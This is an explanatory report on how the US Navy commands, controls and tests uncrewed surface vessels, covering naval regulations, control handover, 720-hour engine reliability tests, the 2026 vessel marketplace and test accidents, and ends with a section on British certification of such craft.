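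Operators who complete the training and associated qualifications may also wear the Navy's existing craftmaster insignia, Navy Times (2026) reported. According to the U.S. Navy's *Craftmaster Insignia* (2022), the badge recognises the people in charge of "independently operating non-combatant craft", such as boat captains. It suits the operators because they still do ordinary boat handling, going aboard to guide a medium vessel in and out of port. Navy officials expect future vessels to do this alone, which would probably change who is eligible for the badge, and they are developing a separate qualification for operators. The term "non-combatant" may also no longer fit if the vessels carry the guns that Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, has in mind.

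### Who has to be present

The US Navy Regulations are stricter than international law about where officers must be. Article 0803 requires at least one officer, either in command or eligible to succeed to command, to be "present and ready for duty at each command". If the commanding officer and the second-in-command are both away, their duties pass to the next eligible officer who is present. This text comes from a copy of Chapter 8, *The Commanding Officer*, archived in 2013, and the Navy may have amended it since.

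Whether an unmanned vessel breaks this rule depends on what counts as the command. The article defines a command as an "activity, unit or office". If Division 12 is the command and its vessels are equipment, an officer at Port Hueneme satisfies the rule, just as an officer at an air station does when the squadron's aircraft are flying. If the Navy commissioned one of the vessels as a warship, it would look much more like a separate command with nobody aboard.

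Article 0803 allows the Chief of Naval Operations to authorise an exception. For units of the operating forces, an admiral decides which officers must be present. A commanding officer may also assign a day's command duty to a qualified enlisted sailor, under criteria that an admiral sets. The Navy could therefore keep the article and run unmanned vessels under it, provided that a senior officer made the decision openly.

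Article 0805 is more of an obstacle, and it receives less attention. It provides that "under no circumstances" may any ship be left without "an organized force that will be effective in any emergency", and its title requires that force to be "always present". A team in California can shut down an engine or start a pump by remote control, but it cannot plug a hole in the hull. The Navy could argue that a vessel without people needs less of an emergency force because no lives aboard are at stake, or that a prototype is not a "ship" for this purpose. The second argument would conflict with the Navy's wish to claim the rights of ships for the same vessels. Rewriting the article would be a cleaner solution than either argument.

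Article 0802 makes a commanding officer's responsibility "absolute" unless a competent authority has relieved the officer of it or the regulations provide otherwise. Delegating details to subordinates does not reduce that responsibility. On a destroyer, the captain chooses which officers may stand watch alone and can withdraw that permission overnight. A division commander is equally responsible for an unmanned vessel's navigation, but probably did not choose the software and cannot retrain it. Under the same article, authority should match responsibility. To have matching authority, a division commander would need at least the power to restrict what the software may do or to refuse to sail with it.

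### The vessel that sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt

Seahawk is an example of how the Navy moves a vessel from testing to operations. In January 2026, Miller said that Seahawk and Sea Hunter would stop being experimental and that Seahawk would join a carrier strike group. On 14 April the Navy formally transferred Seahawk from the organisations that develop equipment to the operational fleet, according to Eshleman's (2026) caption in *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*. In September the Navy released pictures of Seahawk and the destroyer USS Chafee practising refuelling, with one vessel astern of the other.

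The Navy has still not named the vessel that deployed in October, but these events make Seahawk the most likely candidate. Other strike groups have carried small unmanned craft aboard their ships; this deployment was new because the vessel was too large to stow. Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy took delivery of it in 2021, and it carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Cao's remark about "more guns" may describe what the October vessel carries, or only what he hopes later ones will carry.

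The Navy has also not disclosed who controlled the vessel. By 16 October the carrier was in Yokosuka, Japan, and Vincent reported that it was bound for the Middle East. At that distance, operators at Port Hueneme would depend on satellites, while a team on a nearby destroyer could use a shorter radio link. The Navy used both a shore centre and a ship in the Pacific in 2023, and it may have done so again. *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center* (Barrett, 2026) describes the carrier's new control room for unmanned systems. That room supports an aircraft, the MQ-25A Stingray, so it is not evidence that anyone aboard the carrier controlled the vessel.

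The choice of control station affects who is in command. If sailors from Squadron 1 stay at the controls in California, their division commander has a strong claim to be the vessel's commanding officer, taking tasks from the strike group's admiral. If the division sends a team to a destroyer, the operators still belong to the division but live and work under the destroyer's captain. If the destroyer's own sailors take over the console, the vessel starts to resemble one of the ship's boats or helicopters, and the captain looks like its commander in practice. The Navy may have settled this in the deployment orders, but it has not explained its choice publicly.

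### If the controlling ship is lost

Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published in November 2026, points out that an enemy can sink the ship controlling the unmanned vessels. When a destroyer loses its captain, article 0803 automatically passes the captain's duties to the second-in-command, who is still aboard. But an unmanned vessel's operators and everyone due to succeed them may all be lost if the controlling ship sinks.

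Authority is simple to pass on, because the strike group can name a second ship in advance, much as naval groups already name alternates for the officers who run air defence or submarine hunting. But the second ship also needs a compatible control station, the codes that let it send commands, and a link that reaches the vessel. Its operators have to know where the vessel is, what it was doing and how much fuel it has left. If they start collecting this information only after the first ship has sunk, the vessel could be out of range by the time they are ready.

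A more robust arrangement would have the second ship receive the vessel's status continuously and hold the codes from the start. This requires paying for extra stations and ties up trained people who may never be needed. It also adds transmissions that an enemy can use to find ships. A shore centre could serve as the alternate at lower cost as long as the satellites work, but in a war in which destroyers are sunk, satellites might well be disabled too.

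If the controlling ship is sunk and nobody can take over, the unmanned vessel follows its lost-link instructions, which may now be wrong. A vessel instructed to head for its controlling ship when it loses contact would steer towards the wreck, and perhaps towards whatever sank the ship. Planners could instead send it to a fixed meeting point or have it search for any friendly station with the right codes. Searching for a station would require strong protection against an enemy who has captured or copied one.

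The division structure helps somewhat, because a commanding officer based in California would survive the sinking of the destroyer. The unmanned vessel would still have an officer who answers for it, even if that officer needed hours or days to regain contact. If everyone who commanded the vessel were aboard the destroyer, the vessel would have no commander until a superior appointed one.

### Tailored forces and the claim about crewed ships

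Caudle expects mixed groups to become normal. On 9 February 2026 he unveiled his Fighting Instructions, a framework for how the Navy organises, trains, equips and fights, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy's "Fighting Instructions"* (2026). The Instructions keep a main battle force of carriers, destroyers and submarines, and add "tailored offsets", cheaper capabilities that the Navy can field quickly against a particular threat. Commanders combine these with conventional ships into "tailored forces" for a particular job. To watch a strait for submarines, for example, a fleet commander might ask for one destroyer and several unmanned vessels with sonar, where today the choice might be between a whole strike group and nothing.

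This loosens the link between a ship and its group. Breaking Defense's *Navy advances plans to reshuffle traditional carrier strike group model* (2026) reports that the plan builds on earlier efforts to swap destroyers between strike groups. In *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the present model of closely knit battle groups to the Second World War. It finds that the Navy has to fix leadership and organisational problems before robotic systems can meet its urgent needs.

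Caudle told DefenseScoop (2026) that the challenge was assembling the technology into packages that regional commanders could request to solve a specific problem, rather than getting the technology itself. He has floated adding an officer to the strike group's staff to command all the group's robotic systems in the air, on the surface and under water. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him comparing the role to "almost a joint task force commander just for these systems alone", while conceding that the Navy was "not there yet".

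Such an officer would give the admiral one person to ask about unmanned systems. But the group already divides its work by task. The officer responsible for hunting submarines wants to direct every sonar in the group, including the one on the unmanned vessel. A robotics commander with authority over the same vessel could give it a conflicting order. The post would work better if its holder kept the vessels running and supplied them to the other commanders, without deciding how to use them in combat.

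Gassler and Trinque compared unmanned systems to the Navy's Scouting Force of a century ago, the cruisers and destroyers that searched for the enemy ahead of the battleships. They expect unmanned vessels to scout, screen, harass and wear down an opponent before the main force finishes the battle. The comparison explains the intended role well, but it leaves out the ships' captains. If a cruiser lost radio contact in 1942, an officer aboard could still decide whether a sighting was worth breaking off the search to report.

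In the same statement, they answered this concern by claiming that crewed ships "will assure command and control" of robotic systems "under the most challenging combat conditions". A crewed ship nearby should help somewhat, because it can use short-range directional radio links, which are generally harder to jam than a satellite link, and its officers see the same weather and enemy. But "assure" is too strong. To keep control, the crewed ship has to stay within range of vessels that the Navy sends forward because the area is dangerous. It may have to transmit when its crew would rather stay silent. It also becomes a more valuable target, since sinking it could disable several vessels. Gassler and Trinque did not publicly offer any test results to support the claim.

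If each group of unmanned vessels needs a destroyer within radio range, the number of destroyers limits how many places those groups can cover. Shephard reports that Caudle, speaking in Venice in October, contrasted the success of unmanned systems on land in Ukraine with operations "across 5,000nmi of Pacific". An opinion article in Breaking Defense criticizes the Fighting Instructions for not specifying the smallest acceptable main battle force or how many offsets would make up for a weak one. The need for ships to control unmanned vessels is another reason to want that minimum.

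C-NOte #4 proposes that the level of autonomy commanders delegate should match "demonstrated situational competency". "Autonomy" here mainly means the freedom of subordinate commanders to act when they cannot reach headquarters, but the same principle could apply to software. A navy might let a vessel continue operating without its communications link only in situations that it has already handled well in trials.

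### The new development centre

In September 2026 the Navy gave much of the work of turning these ideas into procedures to a new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center. Caudle had been considering such a center since at least April, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems* (2026). It opened on 24 September at Little Creek, Virginia, under Rear Admiral Melvin Smith. The center will test equipment, develop tactics and teach sailors to use unmanned systems in the air, on the surface and under water. It reports to Fleet Forces Command, while a separate office in Washington buys the equipment.

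The centre does not command any of the vessels. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center* reports that the centre will not take over existing fleet units or their responsibilities, so that local experiments can continue. One such unit is Task Force 59, which tries out unmanned systems in the Middle East. This arrangement protects units that have learned quickly from real operations. However, two fleets could develop different procedures for the same vessel, which would cause trouble when one lends it to the other.

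*US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) quotes a message on the centre's opening in which Caudle wrote that "a prototype is not combat power". He added that a trained sailor also needs a reliable system and the right support, including "authorities, and command relationships". The centre is therefore a natural place to write the missing rules on who takes over control of an unmanned vessel and how one ship hands control to another.

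### Operational and tactical control

The chain of command from Naval Surface Forces down to Division 12 is mostly administrative and provides trained people and working vessels. Once a vessel deploys, it comes under a different chain, which runs from the regional combatant commander through the fleet to the strike group. US joint doctrine uses two main terms for the authority passed down this second chain.

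Operational control is the authority to organise and employ forces. A commander who has it can assign missions, set objectives and decide which units work together. Tactical control is the narrower authority to direct a unit's movements and manoeuvres in detail for a given task. The unit's parent organisation normally remains responsible for discipline, internal organisation and training. For example, the US Seventh Fleet might have operational control of an unmanned vessel in the western Pacific and give tactical control to a strike group for two weeks of submarine hunting. Division 12 would still look after the vessel's maintenance and its operators' training.

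Transferring control of a crewed ship takes little more than a message. The ship gets a new superior but keeps its captain, who knows what the ship can do and can object to an unsafe order. The same is true of an unmanned vessel if its operators don't change. An Air Force officer running a search could receive tactical control of the vessel, ask for it to move 20 miles north, and rely on sailors in California to get it there safely.

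The difficulty begins if Marines on an island also take over the console, because they would then both direct the vessel's task and do its captain's job of steering clear of other ships. That is more authority than tactical control usually gives. It would make sense for the transfer order to state separately who assigns the tasks and who is responsible for safe navigation. If the vessel is armed, the order would also have to state who may release the weapons.

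Technical standards already separate some of these functions. NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, has five levels, from receiving a drone's data second-hand, through controlling its sensors, to full control, including launch and recovery. The same idea applied to ships would let a partner use a vessel's sonar without steering it. Handover also needs a firm rule, because if the link fails halfway through, the operators at each station may believe that the other station has control. The original operators should remain responsible until the new ones confirm that the vessel is responding to their commands.

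Working with allies adds a legal difficulty, because NATO members keep full command of their own forces and transfer only part of that authority. Under NATO's definition, operational control does not allow an allied commander to split a unit and use its components separately. An unmanned vessel near Norway and its operators in California are arguably components of one unit. A Norwegian commander who wanted to replace those operators with Norwegian sailors might therefore need specific American consent, even after the United States had transferred operational control.

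Even with consent, the Norwegian sailors would be under Norwegian military discipline, which would weaken the vessel's claim to be an American warship with an American military crew. They might also have stricter national rules on the use of force than the Americans who programmed the vessel. It is safer to let the ally set the tasks and keep American operators at the controls, though this requires a longer and more fragile communications link.

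The Navy is nevertheless working towards closer sharing. Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee that she had discussed with the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) how to make their systems almost interchangeable, with similar control software and communications. An allied ship with the authority to control a vessel would then also have the means to do so. Shared software also makes the legal questions more urgent, because an ally could take control within minutes in an emergency, well before the two governments' lawyers could agree on the terms.

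### One officer per hull

Extending the crewed-ship model has clear advantages. The vessel has a commander whom an admiral can call and an investigator can question. It also has a place in the existing systems for maintenance funding, training and promotion, which experimental projects often lack. Trinque told the Senate that the approach uses the vessel's own autonomy without giving up "the accountability or clear direction traditionally associated with command at sea".

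The main objection to giving each unmanned vessel its own commanding officer is the number of officers this would require. The Navy wants about 70 medium unmanned vessels, and Miller said that its small ones grew from four to hundreds during 2025. If each had a commanding officer, a second-in-command and a set of watchkeepers, the Navy would save berths and lifeboats but few people. It also takes longer to train an experienced officer than to build a boat. According to Gassler, the early small vessels were mostly for one-way attack. Such vessels are used once, as torpedoes are, and the Navy does not appoint a commanding officer to each torpedo.

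This argument does not work against the Navy's present practice, though, because a division commander already has several vessels, which is closer to a squadron of aircraft than to a destroyer. The regulations also allow for something in between, since Chapter 8 applies, where pertinent, to aircraft commanders and to petty officers in charge of a craft. The Navy could put one officer in command of a division and a petty officer in charge of each vessel on each watch, much as it has long run its boats.

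The objection applies better to staffing. Squadron 1 has 145 sailors. If they operated only the four prototypes that crossed the Pacific in 2023, that would be about 36 sailors per vessel. At that ratio, 70 vessels would need about 2,500 sailors, roughly the crews of eight destroyers. This almost certainly overstates the eventual need, because the squadron also tests equipment and writes procedures, and it may have more vessels now. But the savings will come only if one team can supervise several vessels at once. That is easy on a calm passage but much harder when jamming, bad weather or an attack means all the vessels need attention together, and the Navy has to staff for those hours too.

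Copying the crewed model could also make commanders too careful. Navies judge captains severely for losing a ship, with good reason when hundreds of people are aboard. Gassler and Trinque want medium unmanned vessels to accept a higher "Acceptable Level of Risk" than crewed ships. But a lieutenant who expects the loss of a vessel to end their career will hesitate to send it where the admiral wants it. The Navy could hold the officer fully responsible for the decision to risk the vessel, but judge that decision by what the officer knew and what the mission was worth, even if the vessel sank.

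The right number of vessels per officer probably depends on what they carry. A medium vessel with a battery of missiles may need its own officer, at least while it is in range of a target, since a mistake could start a war. Six vessels listening for submarines could share an officer.

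## How the US Navy tests ships built to carry no crew

A lieutenant commanding several uncrewed vessels from California cannot send anyone to fix a fuel filter that clogs in mid-ocean. The vessel must keep running without help or stop, so the Navy needs to know before departure whether the machinery will run for weeks without human attention. Congress has required a test of this since 2021, and in 2026 the Navy began choosing builders by how their vessels performed at sea.

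### The cost of a few bunks

Some of the Navy's large prototypes, including Ranger and Mariner, are optionally crewed, so they can sail with or without people. This precaution requires a lot of extra equipment, because a ship that may carry people even occasionally has to keep them alive. It needs fresh air, drinking water, toilets, heating and somewhere to sleep. It also needs a fire alarm, fire-resistant walls between the bunks and the engines, a second way out if smoke blocks the first, and a liferaft. A gas system that smothers an engine fire can also suffocate a mechanic, so it needs a warning and a delay before the gas is released.

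Carrying people shapes a vessel's weight, wiring, ventilation and layout, including the space they need to fight fires and floods, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025). TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* reports that leaving out berths, galleys and toilets lets designers plan the vessel around its mission and makes it faster to build in quantity.

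In July 2025 the Navy invited designs for a Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), an unmanned vessel that would carry weapons and sensors in shipping containers. The invitation, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), still listed accommodation for eight people for up to 14 days as desirable on two of the three versions. However, the Navy put this in the lowest of three tiers of desired features, and within weeks its officers spoke against it. Captain Garrett Miller, whose group receives the vessels, said "we definitely want unmanned", and Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the programme, said that carrying people added requirements, cost and complications.

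The Navy could already learn from one such vessel, Defiant, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had commissioned. In September 2025 Defiant reached Port Hueneme after a first ocean passage of more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. Its trials also included refuelling at sea with nobody on the receiving vessel.

The savings from carrying no crew are limited because mechanics and harbour crews still go aboard. Designers can remove the beds and the kitchen, but a mechanic in the engine compartment still needs light, safe ladders and a way out.

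### What Congress enacted

Congress took up the same idea in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee would have required only that medium unmanned vessels have autonomous operation as their "primary purpose", which would have allowed an occasional crew. The stricter final version became law on 18 December 2025. Section 130 bars the Navy from contracting to build MASC Block 0, the first batch, until the Navy secretary certifies that the vessels are "purpose-built" to operate without human support systems or requirements intended for crewed ships.

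The condition in section 130 applies only to one batch of one programme, so the Navy can keep using optionally crewed ships such as Ranger and Mariner. Within months, the Navy cancelled the MASC competition, the condition's obvious target, and started another under a different name. Read literally, section 130 may not apply to the replacement. Congress could object that the Navy is buying much the same vessels, and the text does not settle the point.

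Section 122 of the same act, which deals with reliability, is harder to avoid because it covers any programme for medium or large unmanned surface vessels, whatever the Navy calls it.

### Thirty days without a mechanic

An unmanned ship has no engineers to change filters, top up oil or notice a bearing running hot, so it needs parts that last longer or spare machinery that starts when the main machinery fails. Sensors can warn operators ashore of a fault, but the operators can usually do little more than slow an engine or switch to another.

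Congress was sceptical of the early plans. For fiscal year 2021 it gave the Navy $238.9 million of the $579.9 million requested for developing large unmanned vessels (O'Rourke, 2021, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*). The defence act for that year also barred the Navy from moving its large unmanned surface vessel into formal development until the machinery had run unattended for 720 hours (30 days).

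*U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023), an announcement from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, describes the first successful test. A Caterpillar diesel generator ran on land in Virginia for 100 hours of preliminary testing and then for the 720-hour test itself, during which nobody could intervene or do any maintenance. Under the rules in NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024), an engine failed if it broke down or showed any problem that would require maintenance during 30 days at sea. An engine with a slow oil leak could therefore fail even if it was still producing full power.

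Six industry teams had passed by December 2024, as NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) reports.

| Engine | What the team tested | Shipbuilder or lead firm |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar 3512C | Electricity generation | Bollinger |
| Caterpillar 3516 | Main propulsion, with its fuel and oil systems | Fincantieri Marinette Marine |
| Cummins QSK95 | Engine paired with an ABB generator | Gibbs & Cox |
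| MTU 20V 4000 M93L | Main propulsion | Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) |
| Cummins QSK60 and QSM11 | Main propulsion and a generator set | L3Harris |
| MTU 8V4000M24S | Engine system for power | Austal USA |

In September 2026 Rolls-Royce, which makes the MTU engines, announced that the Navy had widened its approval of them. The Navy certified the Series 4000, which comes with 8, 12, 16 or 20 cylinders, after two 720-hour tests, according to the company's release in Seapower Magazine, *Rolls-Royce Achieves U.S. Navy Certification for its mtu Engines* (2026). If those were the two tests in the table, the Navy tested the smallest and largest versions and accepted the ones in between based on those results. It certified the smaller Series 2000 based on component tests and thousands of hours of use in the field.

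The 2026 act repealed the 2021 rule and lets the Navy sign a construction contract before the test, as long as the contract requires a 720-hour demonstration. The demonstration covers the main propulsion system, including fuel and lubricating oil, and the system that generates and distributes electricity. It can take place on land or at sea, but the equipment must match what the vessel will carry in form, fit and function. The Navy may not accept a vessel until the secretary certifies to Congress that the demonstration succeeded. Until then, it may advance no more than 80 per cent of the financing payments to a large company, or 90 per cent to a small business.

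The later deadline saves time but weakens the Navy's position if a test goes badly, because by then a shipyard may be building several hulls around the same engine. The test also leaves out much of what can stop a ship, including steering gear, cameras, radios and the software that controls them.

### What a clean run proves

An engine with an even chance of completing any 30-day run will pass one test half of the time and two in a row a quarter of the time, so a fairly unreliable engine can pass. If the chance *r* of completing 30 days stays the same from month to month, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *r*ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of completing a voyage of several months.

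| Chance of completing 30 days | Chance of passing two tests | Chance of completing 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 97% | 94% | 91% |

An engine in the second row passes both tests almost two times in three, yet it would fail on about half of all three-month deployments. At the commonly used 95 per cent confidence level, one clean run rules out only engines with less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 days, and two clean runs rule out those with less than a 22 per cent chance. To show with the same confidence that an engine has at least a 90 per cent chance of completing 30 days, the Navy would need 29 clean runs and no failures. To show the same for 90 days, it would need 86 such runs.

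Even if all six teams' engines were equally reliable, their six passes together would establish only that an engine has at least about a 61 per cent chance of completing 30 days. That figure also assumes that no team failed and tried again. The last team's test in Utah ran for about eleven weeks, from 19 June to 5 September 2024, although the preliminary and final runs together need only five weeks. Setting up the equipment or an interrupted run could account for the extra time, but NAVSEA did not explain it in its announcement.

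These engines are very unlikely to fail half the time. They come from established families of commercial diesels, whose record is much better evidence than one month on a test stand. The Navy's decision to certify the Series 2000 partly on field hours is therefore more sensible than it first appears, provided that the records show every repair a crew made. The 720-hour test is most useful for catching gross faults, such as a pump that fails within two weeks, and for identifying routine jobs that engineers had been doing without recording them.

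Spare machinery can do more for a voyage than further testing. If a vessel needs both of its engines and each has a 90 per cent chance of running for 30 days, the chance that both will last is 81 per cent. If it can get home on either one, its chance of having a working engine throughout rises to 99 per cent. Both figures assume that the engines fail independently, but one tank of dirty fuel can stop both.

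The calculation also assumes that an engine is no more likely to fail in its third month than in its first. Engines wear, so the real odds for long deployments are probably worse than those in the table.

### The marketplace of 2026

The Navy's plans for these vessels have changed repeatedly. In 2025 it merged separate programmes for large and medium vessels into MASC. By April 2026 it had replaced the MASC competition with a "marketplace" for medium unmanned surface vessels. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that companies had already invested enough that the Navy could stop paying for prototypes. Companies would bring their own vessels, and those that succeeded at sea could receive production contracts without another competition.

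According to *Prototype Warfare*, an opinion article by Josh Richards in The Maritime Executive, the Navy asked for a vessel that could carry up to 25 tonnes of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet. It chose seven entries from about two dozen. The U.S. Navy (2026) named the companies on 29 May as Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and HII, and offered $15 million to each one that completed the test.

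On 29 September the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Galliano, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel. It expects the first deliveries before the end of September 2027. Companies had to pass the sea tests to win an order. The other four companies also completed the tests but did not win orders, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026).

*Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) gives Saronic's account of its own trial, in which its 180-foot Marauder went through more than 140 scenarios in eight days of continuous operation. The ship manoeuvred around other vessels and had to detect and follow traffic without using radar. Saronic says that it used the same vessel throughout and that nothing failed.

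That is a good result, but eight days is 192 hours, about a quarter of the run that the law requires before delivery. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real traffic, 140 successes would still be consistent with a failure in about one scenario out of 47. A vessel crossing a busy strait could meet 47 ships in a day. Separate tests are needed to show whether its software follows the collision rules in those encounters.

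Two companies excluded from the selection, Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy, sued in July, according to Ceder (2026), in *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV*. The Navy had rejected Saildrone's proposal on all three of its evaluation criteria, then dropped two of the objections after the company filed its challenge. In October, Judge Philip Hadji of the Court of Federal Claims found that the Navy had treated Saildrone differently from its competitors and had acted in an "arbitrary and capricious manner". The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN's New Procurement Evaluation Program* reports that he ordered a new evaluation. Until the Navy completes it, the Navy may spend no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion budget on production. The 30 vessels already on order cost about $1.2 billion, which is within that limit.

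The case weakens the Navy's claim to reward performance at sea, because officials excluded Saildrone on the basis of its paperwork before it got to the water. The programme also changed hands in August, when the Navy removed Gassler after eight months in the job and gave her responsibilities to Christopher Miller, who already oversaw the purchase of its surface warships, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again*.

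### Two accidents off California

Tests of the Navy's smaller boats in 2025 showed that an unmanned vessel can fail even when its engine works. In August of that year, Reuters reported two accidents during tests off California. In the first, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the unmanned boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment.

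The second accident, a few weeks later in July, involved one boat from BlackSea and one from Saronic. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, the other ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water.

A person with knowledge of the tests told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error. The boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software, which came from other suppliers, had failed to communicate properly. That explanation comes from an anonymous source, not a published investigation. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought the technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

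A 720-hour engine test would have caught neither fault, and the boats were too small for the rule to cover. The capsizing suggests a simpler precaution: the people handling the towline need a physical way to disconnect the engine before they come near. Someone aboard a crewed boat under tow can pull back the throttle, but an uncrewed boat relies on software that may fail to act on a command to stop.

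The accidents slowed the Navy only briefly. In July 2026 it used three of Saronic's 24-foot Corsair boats in strikes on Iranian naval facilities at Bandar Abbas. US Central Command described the strikes as the first combat use of American sea drones.

### Who bears the risk

The Navy has good reason to test quickly and accept losses. When a boat with nobody aboard is wrecked, the Navy loses money but no crew, and engineers learn from the wreck. Richards argues that a 2,500-mile voyage proves an engineering capability, whereas repeated work alongside destroyers and Marines shows commanders how to use the vessel when communications degrade. If certification takes a long time, the approved software could also be out of date by the time the vessel sails.

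Certification before use is meant to protect people who never agreed to take part in a trial. In the first California accident, the captain of a crewed boat ended up in the water. The Navy can choose to risk its own $40 million vessel, but it can't make that choice for a fishing crew in the vessel's path. Fast trials are therefore easiest to justify on a closed range, with trained support crews and a reliable way to cut power. Before a vessel enters shared waters, someone independent of the project should have to confirm that it can avoid other ships and stop safely.

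The Navy's Senior Technical Authorities, who set and approve technical standards throughout a programme, could do this. In testimony to Congress, the U.S. Navy (2021) described assigning them to its unmanned vessels. But in July 2025 Seapower Magazine reported that a committee's defence bill would exempt unmanned vessels from the requirement to have one. The exemption would speed up purchases by removing one of the few people with the authority to refuse approval.

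Some of the financial risk has moved to the builders, who paid to enter the marketplace. Seapower Magazine's *Saronic Awarded Production Contract for Marauder Under U.S. Navy's MUSV Marketplace* (2026) reports that Saronic's contract has a fixed price, which generally means the company has to absorb any overrun. Advance payments are also limited, so a large company building a $40 million vessel would wait for at least $8 million until the 720-hour run succeeds.

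Sailors still bear the risk in combat when an unmanned vessel breaks down. If the vessel's engines stop, a destroyer whose captain was counting on its missiles has to fight without them. Commanders must then either send a crewed ship to tow the vessel away under fire or abandon it with its weapons and codes aboard, which they must be willing to do if they call it expendable.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would press the Navy to deploy unmanned boats faster, according to Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Looks To Restrict USV Deliveries Without Navy CONOPS And Strategy* reports that the same draft would also restrict the vessels until the Navy settles its concept of operations, meaning how it intends to use them. The intended use matters for testing because thirty days is ample for a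 vessel that crosses an ocean and then waits in port for a mechanic, but far too short for one that has to patrol alone for a season.

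## How Britain certifies unmanned naval vessels

The American 720-hour run tests a ship's machinery. British regulators also judge the people and the organisation behind a vessel, in separate decisions. The Royal Navy's Project Beehive boats serve as an example here. In *Uncrewed Systems*, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) told Parliament that the Navy had ordered 20 USVs for £12.3 million, or about £615,000 each. The Coastal Forces Squadron and 47 Commando Royal Marines will use them for operations, training and development.

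Three bodies could have authority over such a boat. The Defence Maritime Regulator writes the safety regulations for military shipping and audits the organisations that operate ships. The Naval Authority issues safety certificates under a charter from the regulator. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency regulates merchant ships. Merchant shipping law does not require the Ministry of Defence to put its own vessels on the civil register, so the defence regulator keeps a separate one, the Defence Shipping Register. The ministry's *Memorandum of understanding* (2024) with the civil agency gives the aim as a standard "at least as good as legislation".

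Bain lists the usual signs that a vessel belongs on the defence side: a Crown servant controls it, the Crown owns or operates it, or it provides a service for British defence. A Beehive boat in naval service easily meets these tests. A prototype that its maker still owns may not meet them, and many of industry's objections to the system come from this difference.

### Vessel or equipment

Every vessel on the defence register needs a named person accountable for its safety. Since January 2026, regulation 601 in the Ministry of Defence's *DMR Regulation Compliance Matrix* (2025) has required this person to submit "all platforms, regardless of assumed status" to the regulator. A project team therefore cannot skip the process by deciding that its craft is only a piece of equipment.

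A registration committee decides whether an unmanned craft is a vessel or equipment. It includes at least the Naval Authority, the organisation that manages the craft's design and upkeep, and whoever is responsible for operating it. Under the Defence Maritime Regulator's 2024 guide to autonomous systems, the committee should consider the craft's length, speed, displacement, role, operating area, and how it looks to other mariners. The guide doesn't set a length or speed at which equipment becomes a vessel. It defines a vessel as a platform for navigation or a defence task that people can operate remotely or that can work without them, and equipment as any other autonomous system. Almost everything a navy puts in the water performs a defence task, so these definitions don't help much and the outcome depends on the committee's judgment.

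If the committee classes the craft as a vessel, the collision regulations and the other rules for ships apply to it. If the committee classes it as equipment, its operator must still protect other people at sea. The regulator decides case by case, on evidence from the accountable person, whether the operator must also follow the collision regulations near shipping. A Beehive boat would almost certainly be classed as a vessel, because it travels under its own power and takes part in operations.

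The label could also matter abroad. When China took an American glider in 2016, it called the craft a "device". Britain would find it harder to reject that description of one of its own craft if its regulator had classed the craft as equipment. The guide tells project teams to consult naval lawyers if they are unsure how a craft's status affects its use outside British territorial waters.

Entry on the register allows a vessel to fly the White Ensign or the Blue Ensign and to use the exemptions that Parliament has given defence, but it does not settle whether the vessel is a warship. The Defence Maritime Regulator's glossary copies the definition of a warship from Article 29. Unlike the American handbook, it does not add that the crew may be elsewhere.

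### From the register to the sea

A vessel's risk category (high, medium or low) determines how much certification it needs. High- and medium-risk vessels need Naval Authority certificates for their key hazards, the main dangers to life. The category applies to a particular use of the vessel, so it can change. An unarmed Beehive boat that stays within sight of its operator on a closed range presents much less risk than the same boat carrying explosives beyond the horizon. If the Royal Marines wanted to switch the boat between these uses, the accountable person would have to check with the Naval Authority and the regulator whether its category had changed.

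The Naval Authority and the organisation that manages the boat's design then agree a certification strategy, which sets out what the boat is for and which standards it will meet. Surveyors check the plans, inspect the finished boat and watch its trials. Private firms and classification societies do some of this work for the Naval Authority, which has over 2,500 boats under 24 metres to certify, according to the Submarine Delivery Agency's *Open Framework for Boat Recognised Organisations* (2026). Under regulation 604, a boat may not operate without the certificates that its register entry and certification strategy require.

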